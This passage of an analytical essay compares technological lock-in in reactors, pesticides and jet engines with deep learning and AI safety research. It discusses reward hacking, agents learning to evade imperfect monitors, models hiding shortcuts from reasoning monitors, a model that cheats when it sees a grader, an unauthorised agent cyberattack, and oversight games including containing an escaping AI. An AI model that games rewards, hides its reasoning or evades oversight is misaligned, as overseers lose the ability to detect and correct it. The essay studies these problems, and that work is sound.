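Genetic engineering was also radically new, but it fitted the dominant technology in agriculture, which was large-scale, single-crop farming with heavy use of chemicals. A farmer could buy a new seed and change little else. Research funders favoured genetic engineering because it improved this kind of farming without replacing it.

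### Pesticides and the older alternative

Integrated pest management, the alternative to modern synthetic pesticides, existed before those pesticides were introduced and became dominant. Farmers who practise it rely on crop rotation and the pests' natural enemies, and control a pest only when the damage would cost more than the treatment. Kogan (1998), in *Integrated Pest Management*, traces the approach to the late 1800s, and the National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) describes successful biological control in Californian citrus groves by 1890.

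Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, use increasing returns to explain why chemical pest control remains dominant. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, set out the main mechanisms. Research on chemical control had received about five times as much funding as research on biological control. Farmers had also learned to spray, while integrated pest management needs detailed knowledge of each crop and region. A farmer who relies on predatory insects will soon lose them if the neighbours keep spraying. The first farmer in a valley to switch would lose money, even though all of them might gain by switching together.

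Advice to farmers can also favor pesticides. Rosenheim and Culshaw Maurer (2025) report that the largest group of pest advisers they describe works for chemical retailers. These advisers give farmers free recommendations and earn commissions on pesticide sales.

The weak point is again the claim that the winning technology was worse, which Wolff and Recke assume for the sake of their analysis. *Control Failures Following Insecticide Applications in Commercial Agriculture* (Rosenheim, 2021) examined 50 commercial treatments and found only one severe failure. On average, the insecticides reduced the target pests to 19% of their earlier numbers. A farmer who fears losing a crop has good reason to value that reliability. The National Research Council warns that, over longer periods, pests become resistant and sprays kill the insects that would have eaten them. Spraying can therefore be sensible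 for each farmer every year but still bad for farming as a whole.

### How similar is AI?

| | Light-water reactors | Genetic engineering and pesticides | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for research on safety or alternatives? | Governments and the nuclear industry | Companies where they can patent or sell the result, otherwise mostly the public | AI companies, philanthropists and some governments |
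| Did the alternative exist as a working design? | Gas and heavy-water reactors did, but PIUS did not | Yes, on real farms | No verifiable system has comparable abilities |
| How long does equipment last? | Decades | A season for most seed and sprays | A few years for chips, longer for buildings |
| Did regulation fix the design in place? | Partly, through required additions to existing plants | Patent law helped genetic engineering, but a European moratorium held it back | Very little so far |

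AI research seems most similar to agricultural research in how researchers choose their topics. An experiment on a language model gives results sooner than a new theory of agents, just as a laboratory test that takes days gives results sooner than a field trial. Google DeepMind's safety researchers assume that the current paradigm will continue, much as agricultural scientists prepared for the kind of farm they thought most probable. Planning this way is reasonable for any one team, but if nearly every team does it, they make the current paradigm more likely to continue.

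Funding is a greater concern in AI than it was in nuclear power. A government agency paid for much reactor research, and a regulator could order safety improvements at every plant. AI companies employ many of the people who study the safety of their products and decide what most of those people work on. The history of agricultural research suggests that outside funding may not fully correct this. When the drug and seed company Novartis funded research at the University of California, an external review found that participants tended to define the public good as research that leads to commercial products.

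AI developers are much less tied to their equipment than nuclear plant owners are. A reactor runs for decades, and Weinberg's *New Life for Nuclear Power* (2003) described owners greatly extending the lives of existing plants. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so they have more chances to change approach. Regulation has also done less to lock AI into one design. American nuclear regulators often required all plants to correct a fault found in one, and Weinberg and colleagues were unsure whether these regulators would adapt to a reactor that needed fewer safeguards. No AI regulator has yet built up such detailed rules, though safety standards for trained networks could have a similar effect.

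Vanloqueren and Baret observe that slowing one technology does not automatically support another. Environmental groups, for example, put more effort into stopping genetically modified crops than into research on agroecology. Similarly, a pause in AI development would give researchers time to develop other approaches, but they would still need funding.

The comparison is weakest on the alternative to the dominant technology. Agent foundations is a body of theory, so it does not compete with deep learning the way a gas-cooled reactor competes with a water-cooled one. A closer counterpart to PIUS would be an AI system built so that people could verify what it will do, as in Conjecture's plan for explicit programs or some versions of "guaranteed safe" AI. But PIUS would have supplied the same electricity as any other reactor, so a buyer would have had to compare only cost, reliability and safety.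 Nobody knows whether a verifiable AI system could do most of what trained networks do, and those networks keep improving while people try to build one.

Adding safeguards may also work less well in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear engineers worry about common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several protections at once, and German designers kept equipment far apart to prevent them. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will fail together once in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if whatever defeats one also defeats the other. AI developers who use one model to monitor a similar one cannot make their failures independent by physically separating them, and a capable model, unlike a failing pump, might look for the weakness the two share.

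Reactor designers also knew what they had to prevent. They could calculate how fast an uncooled core would heat up, then look for a design that always kept the core covered with water. AI researchers have no comparable account of what a safe system must do, and agent foundations is partly an attempt to provide one. In this respect it resembles ecology, the science behind agroecology. Vanloqueren and Baret quote a scientist named Weiner, who admitted that ecology could not yet answer many of agricultural researchers' questions. Weiner argued that they should pursue ecology anyway, because nobody can solve traffic problems by engineering cars alone, even if car engineering is much more advanced than traffic engineering. The argument applies to AI only if some safety problems are like traffic, and could remain unsolved even after people had studied individual neural networks very thoroughly.

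## What is a presumptive anomaly, and does deep learning face one?

The engine of the American B-29 bomber is an example of functional failure, Constant's term for a technology that observably performs badly in use. It leaked oil, overheated and caught fire in the air, and in February 1943 it caused a prototype to crash. These problems were obvious without a scientific theory. According to NASA's (2023) history of the laboratory that worked on the engine, tests there solved many of them. For instance, engineers extended the plates that steered air around the cylinders, which made the engine run much cooler.

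A presumptive anomaly arises when "assumptions derived from science" give reason to expect that a technology will fail in the future or that an alternative will be better, according to Constant's definition, quoted by Carignani (2018) in *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation*. It can arise while the technology is working well and still improving. Hronszky points out that Kuhn's account of science has no equivalent. Deep learning is working well and still improving, so a good reason to leave it now would probably have to be a presumptive anomaly.

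### Why propellers had a speed limit

A propeller blade is a small wing, and its tip moves faster than the aircraft because it rotates as well as moving forward. If a ten-foot propeller turns 1,500 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 250 miles per hour, its tip moves through the air at about 78% of the speed of sound at sea level. At 500 miles per hour the figure is 96%, and at the same flying speed at 30,000 feet, where sound travels more slowly in the cold air, the tip is supersonic. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blade, its drag rises sharply and it loses lift, so the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power.

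Much of the science was available early. Anderson reports in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* that German researchers had the theory needed to calculate shock waves by 1908, five years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Propeller tips sometimes passed the speed of sound during the First World War. In 1920 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, who worked on propellers for the US Army, published measurements of a small wing section that abruptly lost lift at about 350 miles per hour. By 1935 leading aerodynamicists were seriously discussing supersonic flight at a conference in Rome. Hans von Ohain, who later designed Germany's first turbojet, said the conference should have terrified the makers of piston engines, but their engines were still getting better and they took no notice.

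### Seventy per cent at any speed

American engineers also had a calculation that seemed to rule out jet propulsion, the obvious alternative. In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, published in 1923 by the US government's aeronautics committee (NACA), Buckingham compared an ordinary engine and propeller with a jet that would compress air, burn fuel in it and release the hot gas through a nozzle. At 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then expected, the jet would use about four times as much fuel for the same useful power, and its machinery would be heavier and more complicated. Buckingham saw no prospect "at present" that a jet of this sort would ever be practical, even for military aircraft.

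*Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter in a NASA history of the committee's Langley laboratory, attributes this verdict partly to an assumption that aircraft turbines would be as large and heavy as industrial ones. But the jet in the 1923 report had no turbine. An ordinary aircraft engine drove a piston compressor, because Buckingham thought that turbine-driven compressors could not compress the air enough. Two other assumptions may have mattered more. He did the calculation at sea-level pressure, although jets work best at high altitude. He also assumed that a propeller would turn 70% of the engine's power into thrust at any flying speed, which ignored the efficiency that propellers would lose at high speeds.

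Even so, his tables show the jet's fuel disadvantage shrinking as speed increases. The jet needs about ten times as much fuel as the propeller at 100 miles per hour, five times as much at 200, four at 250 and three at 350. Anyone who expected much faster aircraft had a reason to extend the calculation to higher speeds.

NACA's engine specialists accepted the conclusion instead. In the late 1920s a naval officer proposed research on a gas-turbine jet, and two of the specialists rejected it as impracticable. Eastman Jacobs, an aerodynamicist at Langley, recommended simple tests, but the head of the laboratory sided with the specialists, though he thought very fast military aircraft might be an exception. Turning down the research was reasonable on a small budget when airlines were trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles per hour. But NACA did not rework Buckingham's problem for 500 miles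 per hour until January 1939, when Jacobs ordered a new analysis.

The new analysis favoured jets, and Langley began building one in 1940. Its engineers kept a piston engine to drive the compressor, partly because this modified the usual power plant rather than replacing it. They didn't know that a German aircraft had already flown with a turbojet. The project was cancelled in 1943. In *Missed Opportunities*, Negrel (1989) blames NACA's failure on its committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology.

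### Who built the jet?

In a turbojet, the hot exhaust turns a turbine that drives the compressor, so the engine needs no pistons. It was invented independently by von Ohain, a physicist, and Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer who filed a patent in 1930. Alan Griffith, Britain's leading expert on gas turbines, doubted the engine could work because no available material would withstand the heat and stress in the turbine. Carignani thinks this was a fair assessment at the time. Better materials came from other industries, including a steel for steam turbines and later one for the exhaust valves of piston engines. Both inventors had engines running by April 1937.

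Constant found that no maker of piston aircraft engines had invented a turbojet or independently developed one. He argued that a community's shared practice keeps its members from recognising radical alternatives. But by the end of 1941 American companies were developing at least seven gas-turbine engines, including one at Pratt & Whitney, a leading maker of piston engines. Many experts wanted the turbine to drive a propeller, which would use more of their existing knowledge. American piston-engine makers also had less chance to contribute because the government deliberately left them off its jet committee in 1941, apparently over their interest in the status quo.

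NASA's history of the engine laboratory also disputes part of Constant's explanation, finding little evidence that the limits of propellers influenced Whittle or von Ohain. They seem to have wanted a simple, light engine suited to flight. Giffard (2018) argues in *What is technical success?* that wartime Germany adopted jets largely because they were cheaper and simpler than advanced piston engines, though worse in some important respects. The anomaly was real, but it may not have caused the switch to jets.

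It was still an unusually good argument for looking beyond the propeller. Aerodynamic theory gave an approximate speed at which the problem would start. Aircraft were approaching that speed, and the military had a use for planes that fast. Griffith wrote in 1937 that a jet would be useful only for special purposes such as short bursts of high speed at high altitude, and four years later Britain wanted that capability to intercept German bombers. Finally, another kind of engine did not have the problem. Few arguments about the limits of deep learning have all of these features.

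### Do errors pile up in long answers?

Yann LeCun, who has long called language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI, offered something like a quantitative theory in talks he gave in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

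The formula is right only if errors are independent and a model can never recover from one. If a model that has gone wrong instead has a 1% chance at each token of getting back on course, its chance of being on course levels off at about 91%, however long the answer is. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length and often correct themselves. These models usually do better on hard problems when they write more. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, which would be almost impossible if LeCun's premises held.

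LeCun also argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received in training. This is a poor measure of what either has learned, since most of what a child sees is repetitive. In a January 2022 interview, he made the more testable prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year, though this does not show that text is enough to teach a robot to clear the table.

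LeCun's alternative is a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen, without predicting every pixel or word. He left Meta to start a company based on this idea. His system would still be a neural network that learns from large amounts of data, so his argument, if correct, is a reason to abandon language models but not deep learning.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a related limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer does a fixed number of computational steps for each token, which severely restricts what it can work out in a single pass. For example, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no such network can keep track of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. They later proved that the restriction largely disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps, such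 as the position of the cups after each swap.

This is a presumptive anomaly for models that have to answer immediately. There is a mathematical theory, a known condition under which these models will fail, and a better method. But the better method uses the same network, and developers were already using that method because it worked.

### Learning from people or from experience

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Rich Sutton called language models a dead end. This surprised many people who believe in scaling, among whom his *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text. He argued that a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether it acted well. He thought an intelligent system must act, see the results and keep learning from them. He expected such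 systems to overtake language models, much as general methods had earlier overtaken programs full of human knowledge.

Part of Sutton's argument has held up well, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But they nearly always start with a model trained on human text, which he doubted was a good foundation. If such models were a dead end, applying reinforcement learning to them should have stopped producing gains fairly soon, and so far it has not. Reinforcement learning with neural networks is also deep learning, so most of his argument again concerns which direction to take within the paradigm. He came closer to challenging the paradigm itself when he said that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. That is a serious criticism, but he did not use it to identify a task that networks would never manage.

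The part about continued learning is harder to dismiss. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the model does not learn from a user's corrections the way an employee would. In an essay in June 2025, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away, and writing better instructions for the next one. He thought this would greatly limit the use of AI in office work, but he expected the limit to be temporary and guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as people do by about 2032. Developers have partly got around the problem with longer inputs and files in which an agent keeps notes, though notes work much less well than practice.

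Continuing to train the network might not work either. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. It reached up to 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The network had gradually lost its ability to learn. A modified training algorithm that keeps resetting a few of the least useful units largely prevented this.

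These results resemble a presumptive anomaly in that ordinary training works well now but may fail if developers want models that never stop learning. But they come from experiments rather than from a theory that predicts when a large language model would lose its ability to learn, and the remedy is a small change to the usual algorithm.

### Running out of text

Limits on data are the easiest to put a date on. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens of training data, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This excludes poor-quality text and allows for using the rest several times. They expected developers to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version of the study, they had predicted that high-quality text would run out before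 2026. They revised this partly because repeated and filtered web text turned out to be more useful than they had thought.

A rough calculation suggests that a data shortage would slow progress gradually rather than stop it abruptly. Shah and colleagues expect a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation to be feasible in 2030. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size, that run would need roughly 800 trillion tokens. A developer with only 300 trillion could use the computation to train a larger model. According to the scaling law with its corrected constants, the part of the loss that scaling can remove would then be only about 4% higher, as if the developer had lost a fifth of the computation. The shortage would become more serious with further scaling, because making the model even larger could not reduce the loss due to finite data. This calculation extrapolates the law far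 beyond the models used to fit it, and the larger model would be expensive to run.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pre-training "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI had already released a model whose answers improved when it reasoned for longer. Developers have since put much of their extra computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems and needs little new human text.

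The text limit therefore meets Constant's definition, but only for pre-training on human text, not for deep learning as a whole. Unlike with the jet, established companies developed the alternative themselves, and they did so before the old method had reached its limit. One would expect this if the alternative used the same networks, chips and staff.

Carignani quotes Khan and colleagues (2014), who called the approaching end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, a presumptive anomaly. Components are already close to the size of atoms, so they cannot keep shrinking. Deep learning would suffer if computation stopped getting cheaper, but so would most other ways of building AI. So far, developers have kept increasing their computation by using specialised chips and spending more.

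### Three quarters of the experts

Sceptics have often cited a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most of the 475 respondents were academics. The survey did not ask them to agree on a reason, so some may have had LeCun's argument in mind, others Sutton's, and others a general feeling that something was missing.

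An opinion poll cannot be a presumptive anomaly, however well informed its respondents are. NACA's engine specialists also largely agreed with each other in the 1920s. The survey's prediction is also hard to test, because people disagree about what general intelligence is and which methods counted as "current" in 2025. Any respondents who expected neural networks to stop improving soon were wrong, but those who meant that larger models trained only to predict text would not be enough have a good case, since developers have added a great deal to that approach.

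### What 2026 adds

The strongest evidence against a general limit on reasoning is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. The proof was not in any training data, so it counts heavily against the idea that these systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written. It also makes it very hard to believe that errors inevitably ruin long chains of reasoning.

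Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability.

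Epoch AI tested one kind of open-ended work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

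This task does not fit clearly on either side of the chasm. Anyone can measure whether a training method works, but each measurement requires an expensive experiment, whereas checking a formal proof usually costs little. The important difference between tasks may therefore be how much a model can practise them. If so, the gap should shrink where experiments become less expensive or where skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to other work. If they do not carry over, the gap could last a long time.

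No theory predicts how far they will carry over, so the gap is not yet a presumptive anomaly. It is closer to a functional failure, since models are already visibly doing badly at something people want done. Developers are likely to respond as the B-29's engineers did, by trying to repair the system they have. One experiment with two models is weak evidence that repair will fail.

None of these arguments amounts to a presumptive anomaly for deep learning as a whole. The proven limit on single-pass reasoning and the estimated limit on human text come closest to Constant's definition, but both apply only to particular ways of using neural networks, and developers found another way to use them. The alternatives that critics propose are mostly neural networks too. Whittle described an engine without pistons in 1930, years before anyone could build a good one, but nobody has described an equally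 specific replacement for trained networks and given good reason to expect it to do better.

That is a reason to expect deep learning to continue, but a weaker reason to think it has no serious limit. Buckingham's tables showed the jet gaining on the propeller, but 16 years passed before NACA worked out what would happen at 500 miles per hour. A published paper could already contain a similar clue about deep learning, hidden by an assumption as ordinary as assuming that a propeller is 70% efficient at every speed.

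## Do present safety methods face a presumptive anomaly, and would the field respond?

Deep learning could keep improving at what companies want from it while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. The main argument for expecting this is that training on feedback works only if the judge, whether a person or another AI model, can tell good actions from bad ones. Future systems will do more and more things that people cannot judge, so methods that depend on a judge would fail on those systems, perhaps without anyone noticing, even if they had worked on every earlier model.

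### How could supervision fail?

Training mostly works even though judges make mistakes, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples. Mistakes that follow a pattern are dangerous because training can teach the model to exploit the pattern. The model then earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

Clear rules do not solve the problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays if

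g > d × c

where g is the extra reward the agent expects from breaking the rule, d is the chance that the monitor catches it, and c is the penalty. Suppose g is 0.5, c is 2 and d is 30%. The expected penalty is 0.6, so the agent does better by obeying. If more training teaches it to halve its chance of being caught, the expected penalty drops to 0.3 and breaking the rule pays. The extra training has made the agent less safe. Developers could raise the penalty, but monitors also raise false alarms, and an agent that risks a huge penalty for innocent actions may do very little. Separate training in good behaviour may not help either, because an agent that recognises such training can learn to follow the rules only there.

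The premise that people will be unable to judge future systems is less secure, since checking is often easier than doing, as with formal proofs in mathematics. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research lacks this advantage. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, nobody can safely find out what a powerful model would do with a real chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much these prove. They also have to combine many results that may share a mistaken assumption, so the overall safety assessment could be far too confident even if every result is sound.

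Even if people cannot judge a model's work on its hardest tasks, the model might carry over good behaviour from tasks where they can. Language models generalise this way to some extent. But developers would have to predict when a model would do so, because they could not check the result.

### What if the next AI is built differently?

A separate argument is that research on today's models may not apply to systems built on other principles. Google DeepMind concedes in its safety plan that many of the plan's measures would not suit a new paradigm. AI systems may also do much of the research that produces such a paradigm, leaving people little time to study it. Developers could keep using neural networks so that familiar safety tools still worked, but they would forgo any advantage the new design offered.

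This argument is not a presumptive anomaly, because it predicts failure only if the technology changes and does not describe the new technology. Without a description, nobody can work out which methods would fail.

### Is there a theory, a threshold and an alternative?

Critics of the propeller had a theory of why it would fail, an approximate speed at which it would happen, and eventually another engine. For supervision, part of the theory exists. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a language model learns to please an imperfect judge. They treated one large model's ratings as the true standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Under reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

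R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the improvement in true quality, d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is twice β, quality peaks when d is about 2.7 and returns to its initial level when d is about 7.4, while the judge's ratings can keep rising throughout.

This curve has a definite turning point, like the propeller's. But Gao and colleagues could find it only because they had the true standard to compare with. Developers would have no such standard for a system whose work nobody could judge, so they could not measure α and β.

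*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how often oversight succeeds from the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseer. It measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The paper estimates that an overseer 400 points behind in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in a game about judging debates, but only 13.5% in one about spotting a hidden killer, 10.0% in one about finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% in one about containing an AI that is trying to escape. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

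These are quantitative predictions, but the rates differ so much between games that nobody can say which applies to a real system. The rates also decline gradually, without a threshold like the speed of sound. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects trouble especially when AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful. That change doesn't happen at a single point either, since models are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* said that qualitative arguments still dominated the discussion of how training makes traits more common, and offered a framework for measuring the pressures involved.

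Supervision faces a presumptive anomaly, since there is a known mechanism by which methods that work now should fail later. The anomaly is less complete than the propeller's was by 1935. The comparison is weakest on the alternative, because researchers who take the anomaly seriously have no obvious replacement to build. Baum wants a method under which more training makes a system safer, but no developer has one ready for a leading model, and agent foundations research has not produced one.

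### Can AI help people judge AI?

The usual reply is that judges will have help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems, hoping that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best test so far of training with debate. One model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, which was not trained during the experiment, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure the results.

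Without a critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up through much more training. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Sustaining accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

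Debate worked only after the team limited the critic's arguments to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. The judge was also not very weak, since it could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested larger differences in ability, though without training the models. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% of a set of visual puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. Adding a critic still improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points. On puzzles and programming problems, debate added 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no measurable improvement in the other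 two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on a judge.

Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants read arguments between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser who argued for one answer did not help. A weighted vote among several people was 65.3% accurate.

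Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the participants went from worse than guessing to slightly better. That is an impressive correction of false beliefs but a poor basis for training a powerful system. AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

Researchers chose all these questions because they knew the answers, which they needed to score the judges. This leaves open whether honest arguments still win when neither side can point to anything the judge can check.

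### Can AI find better methods of supervision?

AI could also help by doing alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents research how a strong model could learn from a weaker model's unreliable labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

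The two models were small, with roughly half a billion and four billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

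The agents also quickly converged on a few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own labels, unless the team assigned each agent a different direction. If AI systems take over more alignment research, developers may have to impose variety.

Later agents did better at carrying results over to larger models. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had found fixes for ten known failures, including deception, and that the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had experimented on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures (2026)* used preset tests, rather than open-ended human judgment, to decide whether a fix worked. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up work on failures people know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures people don't know how to measure, and expect training to leave AI-written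 research with the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Would gradual progress give people time?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the optimists quoted by *Transformer*, thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He does not expect a new model to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, because models are very expensive and improve slowly during training. He also thinks people could align a slightly stronger model, use it to help align the next, and repeat.

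Small steps help only under certain conditions. In Engels and colleagues' model of such a chain, every step must succeed. The table applies their formula to a total difference of 400 points. It assumes that skill at oversight and skill at evading it each rise by one point for every point of general ability. An overseer with a built-in advantage of 400 points has an even chance against a system 400 points more capable.

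| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in advantage | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Advantage of 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 30.6% |

If the overseer has no advantage, dividing the climb into steps makes failure more likely, because the overseer is weaker at every step. With the advantage, two steps are better than one, but ten are much worse, because each handover is another chance to fail. The assumption that people never notice and repair a failure is harsh, and Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on people being able to do both.

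Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experiments will always correct alignment researchers' mistakes in time. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments corrected them. An alignment team that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before any experiment reveals the mistake. This objection is strongest for models capable of irreversible damage, because developers can try again after a mistake with a weaker model.

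### Would experiments give a warning?

Some warnings have appeared. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the resulting model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model when a user asked for help with terrorism or urged it to escape. However, it would do such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and it could see a grader. The experiment gave a warning, but a team that left out the grader could have concluded that the model was safe.

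A warning can also come late because nobody has built the right test. In March 2026, researchers led by OpenAI published a test of whether models can control what they write in their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models scored 0.1% to 15.4%, and such low scores are reassuring for anyone who monitors that reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

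### A failure that people could see

Google has since described a case in which training made misbehaviour harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that developers penalising a model for taking shortcuts accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

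Cheng quotes Google's full safety report, which describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the model's language would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

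This is a functional failure. The monitor became less useful, and Google could tell because it could also detect shortcuts by examining the solutions. The argument about supervision concerns cases in which nobody has a second way to check.

Developers respond quickly to failures they can see. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic found it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. The company stopped changing the tasks for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process. More than 10% of the training environments had problems, and some human reviewers had dismissed real warnings as false alarms. One month is a short time for such a repair, though Anthropic acted only after the warnings had accumulated.

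### From games to language models

The field would find it harder to respond to a failure that nobody has seen yet. The closest available evidence is how safety researchers adapted when AI itself changed, as it has twice since the mid-2010s.

At the time, leading researchers expected advanced AI to learn mainly by trial and error, as game-playing systems did. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues illustrated safety problems with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A year later, DeepMind published a set of small grid worlds for testing whether agents caused side effects or resisted interruption. Work on safe exploration in simulated worlds became much less prominent once language models became the dominant approach. Language models learn from their training text that people do not want their vases broken, though this does not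 guarantee that they will act accordingly.

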